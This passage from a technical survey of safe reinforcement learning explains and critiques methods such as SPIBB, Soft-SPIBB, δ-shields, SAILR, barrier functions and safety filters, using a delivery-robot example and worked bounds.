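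To apply the theorem, one must know $Q^{\pi_b}$, and a learner with only a fixed set of logged data can merely estimate it. The logs also say little about states that the baseline seldom visits. Research on safe policy improvement, as this field is called, therefore usually settles for a weaker criterion:

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}(s_0)\ \ge\ V^{\pi_b}(s_0)-\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here $s_0$ is the start state, ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The criterion is weaker because an unlucky dataset may produce a bad policy and because it constrains the policy's value only at the start state.

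The second concession can hide a loss. Take "rush, press on" as the baseline, worth 106.7 from a full battery and 90 from a low one. A new policy tosses a coin between going steadily and rushing when full, and always recharges when low. It is worth 110.4 from full and 88.3 from low. If the robot always starts with a full battery, this counts as an improvement, although the robot does worse from every low battery it meets on the way. (Even a true state-wise improvement can offset new harms with larger gains, which a later section takes up.)

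### Confidence bounds from logged runs

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh work from logged runs without building a model of the environment. The user sets a minimum return, such as an estimate of the baseline's return, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm returns a new policy or reports that it found none.

The algorithm estimates the new policy's return by importance sampling. At each step of a logged run, it divides the probability that the new policy would have taken the logged action by the probability that the old policy took it. The product of these ratios is the run's weight. The algorithm multiplies each run's return by its weight and averages the results. Runs that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one get larger weights, so the average is correct in expectation.

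The estimate can vary greatly between datasets. Suppose the old policy tosses a coin whenever the battery is full to choose between going steadily and rushing, and the new policy always goes steadily. A 20-step run from a full battery has a weight above zero only if the coin came up "steady" every time. That happens about once in a million runs, and the weight is then about a million. Most datasets of a few thousand runs would give an estimate of zero. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the run.

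The algorithm therefore calculates a lower confidence bound on the return. Thomas and colleagues offer three methods for this. A concentration inequality relies on no false assumptions but tends to give a very low bound. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is reasonable only with many runs. The bootstrap resamples the logged results 2,000 times to estimate how much their average varies. The t-test and the bootstrap are only "semi-safe", because their error rates can exceed δ when their assumptions fail. In 100,000 trials on a skewed distribution, with an allowed error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality produced no errors, while the bootstrap's error rate was close to 5%.

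The algorithm picks a single candidate policy using a fifth of the runs and tests it once on the rest. Using the same runs for both steps would undermine the guarantee. With just two candidates, the chance of wrongly accepting one can reach 2δ, and a realistic search involves many more.

The researchers tried the method on mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley. The concentration inequality certified an improvement with 900 runs, or with 400 when cross-validation limited overfitting. With 5,000 runs, all three methods reached an optimal policy. An incremental version that gathers new runs with each improved policy needed as few as 50 runs with the bootstrap. For comparison, Kakade and Langford's 2002 method made no changes within the number of runs plotted for a small grid world.

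With δ at 5%, the tests wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of the decisions in mountain car, and never in the grid world or in a marketing problem based on a large company's data. These rates are well below the error rate the user allowed, so the tests were stricter than necessary. The guarantee covers only the minimum return that the user enters. In the experiments this was an estimate of the baseline's performance, and if the estimate is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass.

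### Comparing two policies in the same possible world

A second family of methods builds a model from the logs. For each state *s* and action *a*, the learner estimates the probability of each next state and sets a limit *e*(*s*,*a*) on the total error of these estimates. The set Ξ contains every transition model within these limits, including the true one if the limits are right.

Chow and colleagues show that methods using more computation can be less cautious. Their fastest method lowers the reward of each action in proportion to *e*(*s*,*a*) and then solves an ordinary MDP. The penalty is set as if any state might lead straight to one with the highest conceivable value, which is rarely true. The second method solves a robust MDP to find the policy with the highest worst-case return over Ξ. It takes longer, but it finds a safe new policy whenever the first method does, and sometimes when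 the first does not. A third method, which simulates the estimated world alongside the uncertain one, takes longer still, but improves on the second in the same way.

All three methods assume that the baseline's return is known. If it is uncertain too, the usual test requires the new policy's worst case to beat the baseline's best case. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that the two extremes may belong to different worlds, and that with large errors even the baseline can fail this test against itself. They compare the two policies in the same world instead:

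$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big),$$

where ρ(π,ξ) is the return of π from the start in world ξ. In one of their examples, both policies pass through a state that pays either +10 or −10, depending on the world. On the way there, the new policy earns 1 and the baseline earns nothing. The usual test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the new policy, even though it earns exactly 1 more in both worlds.

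The best solution may have to randomise. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in one world and 1 in the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Each alternative beats the baseline in one world but only ties with it in the other. Choosing between the two with a fair coin earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than the baseline in both worlds.

Petrik and colleagues prove that this less cautious comparison is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even finding the world in which one given policy compares worst with the baseline is NP-hard. For a policy on its own, finding the worst world is like solving an ordinary MDP in which the actions are choices of transitions. With two policies, a single set of transitions must lower the given policy's return while raising the baseline's, and a transition that does one may prevent the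 other. The proof turns a logical formula into a pair of MDPs so that finding the worst world amounts to deciding whether any true-or-false assignment satisfies the formula.

The difficulty disappears if the consequences of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every possible world, and the problem becomes a robust MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm treats these consequences as known by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They argue that logs usually contain plenty of data on those actions.

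They tested this algorithm on a grid that represents customers using a website, with up to 3,000 sampled transitions and 40 repetitions. It improved on the baseline even when the model was poor, whereas optimising for the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline when there were few samples. They also tested it on an energy-trading problem in which the battery's physics was known and only the movement of prices between ten levels was uncertain. The algorithm did best in most cases there too, although those results average only five runs.

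Laroche and colleagues object that nobody has proved the approximation safe. If a baseline takes every action occasionally, setting the error to zero for its actions removes all uncertainty, and the method treats the model as correct. Keeping a guarantee requires an additional safety test, which failed every time in their experiments.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Their own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), limits where the new policy may differ from the old one. It has four steps:

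1. Count how often each pair of state and action occurs in the data, and mark as uncertain every pair with fewer than $N_{\min}$ observations.
2. For each uncertain pair, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to whichever well-observed action has the highest estimated Q-value.
4. Recalculate the Q-values for the new policy in the estimated model, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

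Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain few examples of the third. The new policy also takes the third action with probability 0.2, however good or bad it looks. It gives the remaining 0.8 to the better of the first two.

SPIBB thus makes a separate decision in each state, whereas Petrik and colleagues had criticised earlier methods for either adopting a new policy as a whole or returning the baseline unchanged. SPIBB is also about as fast as ordinary model-based learning, because it never searches for the worst-case environment.

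Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return from the start is within ε of the baseline's, where

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\ -\ \big(\hat V^{\pi}(s_0)-\hat V^{\pi_b}(s_0)\big).$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, and the hats mark values in the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second deducts the improvement the model predicts. Because the user chooses $N_{\min}$, the guarantee doesn't require every action to be well observed, whereas an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues in effect did.

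The first term is very large for realistic amounts of data. One of the test problems is a 5 × 5 grid world with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a single reward of 1 at the goal, so $V_{\max}=1$. With δ = 0.05 and $N_{\min}=20$, a threshold used in the experiments, the first term is about 128, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require about 33 million observations of each state-action pair before the policy could change there. The experiments therefore support the copying rule but can't confirm that the bound is useful at thresholds like 20.

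In the grid world, the baseline was worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB matched or beat the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly short with a low threshold and only ten logged runs. The robust MDP was too cautious. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

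How much SPIBB's caution limits improvement depends on the baseline policy. In random MDPs with 50 states, a baseline only slightly better than random choice was easy to improve. Ordinary learning did so safely, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

A neural-network version of SPIBB steered a simulated helicopter, using datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. A standard deep-learning method produced policies that did much worse than the baseline on average. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average at any threshold of 1 or more, and on its worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The neural-network version replaces exact counts with a measure of how similar other observations are, so the proof for finite MDPs does not cover it.

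A less strict variant of SPIBB lets the policy take uncertain actions less often than the baseline does, though never more often. It has no safety proof, but it was safer than the original in most experiments. This is partly because a reasonable baseline tends to favour good actions, so the actions missing from its data are often bad. The original did slightly better when a random policy collected the data. Both versions need the baseline's action probabilities, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses the case where the learner has to estimate them.

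### A limit on change in each state

Under SPIBB, an action with 19 observations may be frozen while one with 20 is free to change completely. Nadjahi and colleagues replace this threshold with a budget in a method called Soft-SPIBB. Their first theorem also restores the state-wise form of the guarantee, and it follows from the telescoping identity in the first section. With W = V^{π_b}, the identity gives

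$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi_b}(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(s_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],\qquad D(s)=\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi_b}(s,a).$$

D(s) is the gain from following the new policy for one step and then the baseline. The policy improvement theorem requires it to be non-negative in every state, but the learner has only estimates of the Q-values. Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most *e*(*s*,*a*) $V_{\max}$, where *e* now measures the error in Q and shrinks as observations accumulate. Soft-SPIBB limits the total effect of these errors in each state to a budget β:

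$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\ \le\ \beta.$$

If the estimated gain is non-negative, the true gain D(s) is then at least −β $V_{\max}$. Adding up these possible losses over the discounted future gives

$$V^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V^{\pi_b}(s)-\frac{\beta V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

According to Nadjahi and colleagues, the error limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the bound holds in all states simultaneously.

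The policy can now change the probability of a poorly observed action a little, and that of a well-observed action more. Both changes must still be small for the guarantee to be useful. In the same grid world, suppose δ = 0.05, each action has 100 observations, and the user will accept a loss of at most 0.1. Under the error formula that Nadjahi and colleagues use, the policy can move about 0.6 percentage points of probability from one action to another. With 10,000 observations of each action, it can move about 6 percentage points.

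The proof requires the estimated gain over the baseline to be non-negative in every state, and the algorithm ensures this only if it stops after one round of improvement. For further rounds, the researchers prove a different bound, which assumes that errors don't grow too quickly from one step to the next. Checking that assumption requires the true transition probabilities, which the learner lacks. In their experiments, Soft-SPIBB was safer than SPIBB and better on average in a grid world, and it outperformed its competitors in a navigation task with a neural network.

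### Getting more from the same data

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to reduce the uncertainty itself. Wienhöft and colleagues did this statistically in 2023 with a tighter bound for SPIBB, which replaces 2 to the power of the number of states with the square of that number inside the logarithm. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use knowledge about the environment. For example, if the designer knows that the chance of slipping on a grid is the same in every cell, the learner can pool observations from all cells without knowing that chance. With 25 cells and ten observations of an action in each, the estimate for every cell can use 250 observations. This exceeds a threshold of 200, so SPIBB no longer has to copy the baseline for that action.

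The method also removes some actions before using any data. For each state, it computes the return that the agent can secure even if every random outcome goes against it. If an action would return less than this even with every outcome in its favour, no optimal policy takes it. The calculation uses only the rewards and the list of possible next states. A more exact test, based on automated logical reasoning, was too slow. One solver took six hours to determine that it could not remove a single action, and another had not finished checking after twelve hours.

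Engelen and colleagues compared the methods on five environments with 1,024 random seeds each. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in a grid world and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100 in Pac-Man and in a taxi simulation, but had no effect in the other three environments.

A drawback of pooling is that one wrong estimate affects many states. In three environments, some seeds produced policies worse than the baseline, and the drops were larger with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 observations suppressed these drops while keeping the saving in data. Engelen and colleagues stress that every observed drop was within the loss that the guarantee allows. But at the lower threshold, the allowed loss in rock-paper-scissors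 was about 41. A player who wins or loses one point per round can't score above 20 or below −20, so no policy could have broken that guarantee. At the higher threshold, the allowed loss was about 19, nearly as much as a player can win in the whole game.

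## Third view: a safe policy limits the danger from every state

Bounds on value treat a stranded robot only as a robot that has stopped earning. The third view measures failure directly. A designer lists the bad states, and the danger of a policy π in state *s*, written $D^\pi(s)$, is the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state from there. A fixed limit on this probability would be impossible to meet wherever some danger is unavoidable, so the reference is $D^*(s)$, the lowest danger that any policy achieves from *s*:

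$$D^\pi(s)\ \le\ D^*(s)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

The delivery robot can avoid its only bad state, stranded, from both of the other states, so $D^*$ is 0 when full, 0 when low and 1 when stranded.

| Policy | Value when full, low | Danger when full, low |
|---|---|---|
| steady, recharge | 125, 100 | 0, 0 |
| steady, press on | 125, 90 | 0, 1 |
| rush, press on | 106.7, 90 | 1, 1 |
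| rush, recharge | 100, 80 | 0, 0 |

With a tolerance of 20, the bound relative to the optimal value rules out only "rush, recharge" and allows two policies that are certain to strand the robot once its battery is low. A bound on danger with any tolerance below 1 rules out those two policies and allows "rush, recharge".

### The case for a separate measure

A designer could keep a single measure and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot strands itself. The right size for the penalty then depends on the rest of the problem. To make "steady, press on" break the value bound, the penalty must exceed 24 if the tolerance is 20, and 96 if the tolerance is 50. It would also need revising whenever the reward for a delivery changed. A limit on danger is a probability, so it can be set without converting danger into units of reward.

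A measure of danger can also be reused when the task changes, because it depends only on the bad states and on how the environment behaves. In *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019), Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues trained simulated drivers on one circuit and then ran them on a circular one. A driver trained with a penalty for crashes hit the walls of the new circuit, which the researchers attribute to its lack of information about where the walls were. Their own method first computes a danger function without using the reward, then maximises reward using only the actions this function allows. The driver trained with this method finished without an accident.

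A policy can satisfy a bound on danger without being any good at its task. For example, a robot that stayed in its dock forever would satisfy the bound. Researchers therefore treat the bound as a constraint and look for the policy with the highest return that meets it.

### The classical shield

A shield is a monitor that lets a policy's chosen action through or replaces it with a safer one. The classical shield is for failures that must never happen. A state is recoverable if $D^*(s)=0$, meaning that some policy can avoid failure from there with certainty. The shield permits an action exactly when every state the action could lead to is recoverable. It permits the robot to take either action on a full battery but only to recharge on a low one.

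The shield checks one step ahead, but its guarantee covers the whole future. Every recoverable state has at least one permitted action, because the shield permits whatever the zero-danger policy does there. Every permitted action leads to a recoverable state, where the same reasoning applies. No bad state is recoverable, so an agent that starts in a recoverable state never reaches a bad state.

The shield also blocks no more actions than necessary. A blocked action leads, with some positive probability, to a state from which every policy risks failure, so any policy that might take the action has positive danger. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, credit both results to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues.

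The same idea works when some danger is unavoidable. The shield then permits an action if the average of $D^*$ over the next states equals $D^*(s)$, so the action adds no danger. If a policy uses only such actions, its probability of failing within zero steps is 1 in the bad states and 0 elsewhere, which is at most $D^*$ in every state. If its probability of failing within *k* steps is at most $D^*$ in every state, then averaging over the next state shows the same for *k* + 1 steps. The policy's danger is therefore the lowest achievable from every state. This is the certificate lemma with the inequalities reversed, and it needs no discounting.

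The drawback is that the shield blocks an action even if it adds only a tiny risk. One of Heck and colleagues' test problems is a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that ignored safety there fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The classical shield removed the risk entirely, but it allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

### δ-shields

A natural relaxation is to permit actions that add a little danger. Let $Q_D(s,a)$ be the danger of taking action *a* once and then acting as safely as possible, which is the average of $D^*$ over the next states. A δ-shield permits the action if

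$$\delta\cdot Q_D(s,a)\ \le\ D^*(s),$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses (it has nothing to do with the failure probability δ of earlier sections). With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the danger.

Heck and colleagues show with a three-state example that this rule does not limit the danger of the whole policy. In each of the first two states, the agent can move on safely or take an action that fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise has the same result. In the third state, every action fails with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable danger is therefore 0.1 in all three states.

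Suppose the limit on total danger is 0.2. A risky action followed by the safest behaviour fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the rule compares 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 and permits the action. It makes the same comparison in the second state and permits the risky action there too. But a policy that takes both fails with probability

$$1-0.9^3=0.271,$$

which is above the limit.

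No other δ fixes this, because any δ up to 0.526 permits both risky actions and any larger δ forbids both. Yet a policy that takes only one of them has a danger of 0.19, which is within the limit. If the limit were 0.1, which Heck and colleagues also consider, even one risky action would exceed it, and the shield with δ = 0.5 would still permit both.

The failure comes from comparing each action with a fresh reference. When the agent reaches the second state, $D^*$ is 0.1 again, and the rule doesn't count the risk the agent has already run. As with the gaps in value, the total danger is the unavoidable 0.1 plus the increase from each risky action. The first action adds 0.09. The second also adds 0.09, but the agent reaches it only with probability 0.9, so it contributes 0.081, which brings the total to 0.271. With ten such choices in a row instead of two, the danger of always taking the risky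 action would be 0.69, although no single action would appear to have a danger above 0.19.

Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield allows choices that no policy within the limit could make. In other MDPs, it blocks choices that could not have led to a breach.

Their experiments showed both faults. In every test problem some policy could avoid failure entirely, so $D^*$ was 0 at the start, and the multiplicative rule behaved like the classical shield for any δ. They therefore also tried an additive version, which limits the increase in danger instead of the ratio. On a power-management problem, an agent that ignored safety failed with probability 0.479. With limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the additive shield permitted essentially all the agent's actions, and the probability stayed at 0.479. Heck and colleagues'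 own safe shields depend on what the agent has already done. A later section describes them and the proof that no shield can both enforce such a limit and permit every policy that respects it.

Tightening a one-step rule without memory can make it safe. Maeda and colleagues start from a baseline policy and permit an action if taking it and then following the baseline keeps the danger below a threshold. For runs of *T* steps, they prove that a threshold of *c*/*T* keeps the probability of an accident within a limit *c*, provided the baseline meets the threshold too. Dividing by *T* allows for the worst case, in which the new policy departs from the baseline at every step and each departure is as dangerous as the threshold permits. For a limit of 0.1 over 100 steps, the threshold is 0.001.

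In the three-state example, the limit of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.067. Every policy has a danger of at least 0.1, so the method cannot certify any of them, even the safest, which is well within the limit. Maeda and colleagues' more detailed bound on the new policy's danger gets tighter as that policy gets closer to the baseline. But the bound depends on the new policy, so a designer cannot turn it into a fixed rule in advance.

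### Comparing each action with a backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, an algorithm for keeping an agent safe while it is still learning. SAILR needs a backup policy μ that is safe from the start state but doesn't have to collect much reward. "Rush, recharge" would work for the delivery robot.

They measure danger with a discount, so a failure *t* steps away counts as γ^t of a failure. Let *C*(*s*,*a*) be an estimate of the discounted danger of taking action *a* once and then following the backup, and let *C*(*s*,μ) be the average of this estimate over the backup's own actions. SAILR hands control to the backup whenever

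$$C(s,a)-C(s,\mu)\ >\ \eta,$$

where η is a small threshold. The left side is the action's advantage, here an advantage in danger, so lower is better. For the robot with a low battery and γ = 0.8, pressing on once leads to failure with probability 1/8 one step later, so its advantage over recharging is 0.8/8 = 0.1.

If η = 0 and the estimates are exact, no permitted action is more dangerous than the backup. The policy improvement theorem, applied to danger instead of value, then shows that the shielded agent is at least as safe as the backup. In general, the shielded agent's discounted danger from the start state is at most

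$$C(s_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The quantity σ measures how far the estimates fall short of a one-step check. The check requires *C*(*s*,*a*) to be at least γ times the average estimate for the next state under the backup, with failure counting as 1. When σ = 0, the estimates can overstate the backup's danger but never understate it.

Unlike the δ-shield, this rule limits the total danger, because the second term allows for an increase of η at every step. The limit is useful only if η is very small. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0, a threshold of 0.001 allows up to 0.1 of extra danger, and a threshold of 0.01 allows up to 1, which is no guarantee. Errors in the estimates add up in the same way. If an otherwise valid *C* is off by up to 0.001 everywhere, the bound loosens by about 0.2.

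Wagener and colleagues considered it important to use the advantage instead of the raw danger. Even a shielded agent may occasionally enter a state where the backup is sure to fail. A rule that blocked every action above some fixed danger would intervene constantly there, to no purpose. In such a state the advantage of every action is at most zero, so SAILR does not intervene. The drawback, as with every trusted reference, is that SAILR permits risks that the backup would take. If the robot's backup pressed on at low battery, SAILR would permit pressing on too.

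During training, the learner receives a reward of −1 whenever the backup takes over, and its episode ends there as far as the learning algorithm is concerned. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore discover that it should avoid blocked actions, and the final policy can run without the shield. Suppose η = 0, the estimates pass the one-step check, and the learned policy is within ε of the best return in this modified problem. Then its discounted danger without the shield is at most *C*(*s*₀,μ) + ε. Its return falls short of any rival policy's by at most

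$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P+\varepsilon,$$

where *P* is the discounted probability that the shield would ever have overridden the rival. With γ = 0.99, a rival whose *P* is 1% could be ahead by 2, out of a maximum return of 100. A backup with the lowest achievable danger leaves the learner the most freedom among the safest rules.

The same ε appears in both guarantees, but returns can reach 100 while probabilities cannot exceed 1. An ε of 1 therefore allows a loss of only 1% of the maximum possible return, but makes the safety guarantee empty. The guarantee for the shielded agent during training contains no ε and is much stronger. In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training runs of standard safe-learning methods, and its final policies earned competitive returns without the shield.

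### Value functions as barriers

Control engineers have their own one-step test for safety, based on a control barrier function *h*. This function gives each state a number, which must be negative in every unsafe state. From any state where *h* is at least zero, some action must lead to a next state where *h* is at least (1 − α) times its current value, for a chosen α between 0 and 1. If an agent starts in such a state and always takes such actions, *h* can fall toward zero but never below it, so the agent never enters an unsafe state. Finding a suitable *h* for a complex system is difficult.

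*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows that reinforcement learning can produce a control barrier function. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that does not lead to an unsafe state, and the episode ends when it enters one. The environment must be deterministic. A state from which the agent can stay safe forever has an optimal value of 1/(1 − γ), while a state from which it must fail within *k* steps has a value of (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

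With γ = 0.99, safe states have value exactly 100. If every doomed state leads to failure within ten steps, doomed states have value at most 9.6, so no state has a value in between. Subtracting any threshold between 9.6 and 100 from the optimal value function gives a valid barrier function. A learned value function also works if the threshold is in the middle of this range and the error is below 45 in every state.

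Both assumptions matter a great deal. If failure can take up to 500 steps, the permitted error shrinks from 45 to 0.33. If outcomes are random, the empty range disappears. For example, a state in which the agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, whatever it does, is worth about 50, which is the threshold Tan and colleagues used in their experiments.

In one experiment, networks were trained on CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Validity was the share of states where both barrier conditions held, and coverage was the share that the value function classified as safe. A standard network earned an average return of 493, close to the 500 earned by a version whose output was limited to the possible range of values. But the standard network's validity was only 48%, compared with 75% for the limited version, while its coverage was higher, at 77% compared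 with 48%. Training the network directly on examples of unsafe states improved validity further. An agent can thus perform almost perfectly with a value function that is useless as a safety certificate, because good performance depends on the few states the agent usually visits.

### Actions that leave a good future possible

Berdoz and Wattenhofer, whose near-optimal policies required an extremely accurate model of society, offer a weaker standard for less accurate models. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define destructive states by welfare instead of a list, as those from which not even the best policy can achieve a future welfare of ω. A policy is δ-ω-safe if, in any state, every action *a* that it might take satisfies

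$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^*(s')\big]\ \ge\ \omega$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where V* is the optimal future welfare. The probability allows for errors in the check.

They show how to impose this on any policy, including one built on a language model whose workings nobody understands. The planner from their existence theorem estimates the optimal welfare after each available action. An action is permitted if the estimate, which includes the immediate welfare, is at least

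$$\gamma\omega+U_{\max}+\alpha.$$

The highest possible one-step welfare, $U_{\max}$, appears because a high estimate might come entirely from the next step, with nothing good after it. The margin α covers sampling and model errors. The policy then chooses only among the permitted actions.

This standard can be met with much worse models than near-optimality can. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, if one-step welfare lies between 0 and 1, future welfare lies between 0 and 10, and ω is 5, the coin-toss error of a quarter of a percentage point gives a margin of only 0.5 and a threshold of 6, assuming unlimited simulation. The same error made the near-optimal guarantee empty. An error of 2.25 percentage points raises the threshold to 10, the highest welfare possible, so practically no action passes. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that with a poor model the policy will not act.

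The delivery robot example illustrates what the standard certifies, using the robot's reward as welfare. The expected optimal value after each action is 125 for going steadily or recharging, 112.5 for rushing and 87.5 for pressing on.

With ω = 110, "rush, recharge" is safe because both its actions pass. After rushing, the best policy could expect 112.5 from the next state, but this policy will earn only 90. The standard ensures that recovery is possible but does not require the policy to recover.

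With ω = 80, pressing on also counts as safe. Seven times out of eight it leaves the robot in the low-battery state, which is worth 100, and otherwise it leaves the robot stranded, so the average value is above 80. A robot that always presses on is therefore certain to end up stranded, even though every action it takes before then counts as safe. With these values, an action could lead to a worthless state 36% of the time and still count as safe.

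Once stranded, the robot has no safe action left. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that a restricted policy may run out of actions and then stop operating. They add that society is then, with high probability, not in a destructive state. The definition doesn't support this, because it limits only an average over the possible next states. The classical shield avoids the problem because it requires every possible outcome to be recoverable, so there is always a permitted action at the next step. Stopping may also be harmful in itself, and the model has no action that represents it.

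### Learning under a perfect filter

Many researchers have reported that overriding an agent's actions harms its learning or limits what it can eventually achieve. An agent that doesn't know about the override may waver and keep attempting the same unsafe action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that overriding need not limit what the agent can eventually achieve.

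They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which an agent can remain forever without failing. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in Ω*. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so it serves the same purpose as the classical shield, including in systems with continuous states.

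The theorem has three parts. An agent that trains behind the filter never leaves Ω*. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges here. And if the learned policy is within ε of the best return available behind the filter, then policy and filter together satisfy

$$V^{\pi}(s)\ \ge\ V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ in } \Omega^*,$$

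where $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ is the highest value of any policy that never fails. This is a state-wise value bound of the first kind, with the best safe policy as the reference.

This is because the filter turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with the same set of safe behaviours. It leaves every safe policy and its return unchanged, and converts every other policy into a safe one. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy.

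The agent must keep the filter after training. With the filter on, a robot that tries to press on at low battery recharges instead, so the two actions look equally good and the learner may settle on either. If the filter were then removed, a robot that had learned to press on would strand itself. SAILR's penalty for interventions prevents this, but with the penalty, the exact optimality result no longer holds.

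The theorem assumes that training starts inside Ω*, that the transitions and rewards do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. Ω* must not be empty, which excludes problems like the three-state example, where every policy has some danger. The result covers only the eventual return, not how long learning takes. The best safe policy may be much worse than the best policy overall. If the reward for pressing on were 40 instead of 27, the optimal value from a low battery would be 133, while the best safe policy would still have a value of 100.

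A perfect filter is hard to build because exact methods for computing Ω* do not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions. The simulated car in Oh and colleagues' experiments had more than 40. They trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimated which states are safe, and built two filters from these. The first used the network's estimate. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and permitted the action only if the car then reached a known safe state, such as a complete stop.

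On two driving tasks, with five training runs each, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than two standard methods did. Agents trained with either filter finished with returns at least as high as those of the standard methods. On one task, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster, probably because the agent spent less time on dangerous manoeuvres. Neither filter is known to be perfect in the theorem's sense; the simulation-based one may reject safe actions from which its fallback cannot stop the car in time. Its ability to prevent every violation also depended on having a simulator and a state in which the car could remain safely forever.

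## Can the qualifying policies be listed action by action?

A classical shield fixes a set of permitted actions for each state, and any agent that keeps to them is safe, however it chooses among them. A similar list would be useful for a bound on value. A monitor could enforce it without knowing the agent's policy, and a doctor could use it to see which treatments are acceptable. Ideally, one list would allow every policy that meets the bound and no others.

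When no loss is tolerated, the qualifying policies are exactly those that use only optimal actions, so they can be described by listing the optimal actions in each state. These actions have a gap of zero, and by the gap identity a policy that uses only them loses nothing from any state. A policy that takes an action with a positive gap in some state, even occasionally, loses value when it starts there. A policy may randomise among the listed actions or choose differently on each visit, because every gap is still zero.

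### A cap on each action's gap

The usual name for a policy that stays within ε of the optimum from every state is ε-optimal. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) defines the term for every ε from 0 upwards, so that a 0-optimal policy is an optimal one. For positive ε, the certificate lemma gives a list straight away. With floors of V* − ε, an action *a* passes the one-step check in state *s* if

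$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V^*(s')-\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ V^*(s)-\varepsilon.$$

The left side equals $Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\varepsilon$, so the condition becomes

$$g(s,a)\ \le\ (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon.$$

Any policy that uses only actions with gaps this small meets the bound. Tang and colleagues reach the same rule by adding up losses, since a loss of at most *c* at every step adds up to at most *c*/(1−γ). For the delivery robot, with γ = 0.8 and a tolerance of 20, the largest allowed gap is 4. The list includes pressing on, whose gap is 100 − 97 = 3, but not rushing, whose gap is 125 − 118 = 7.

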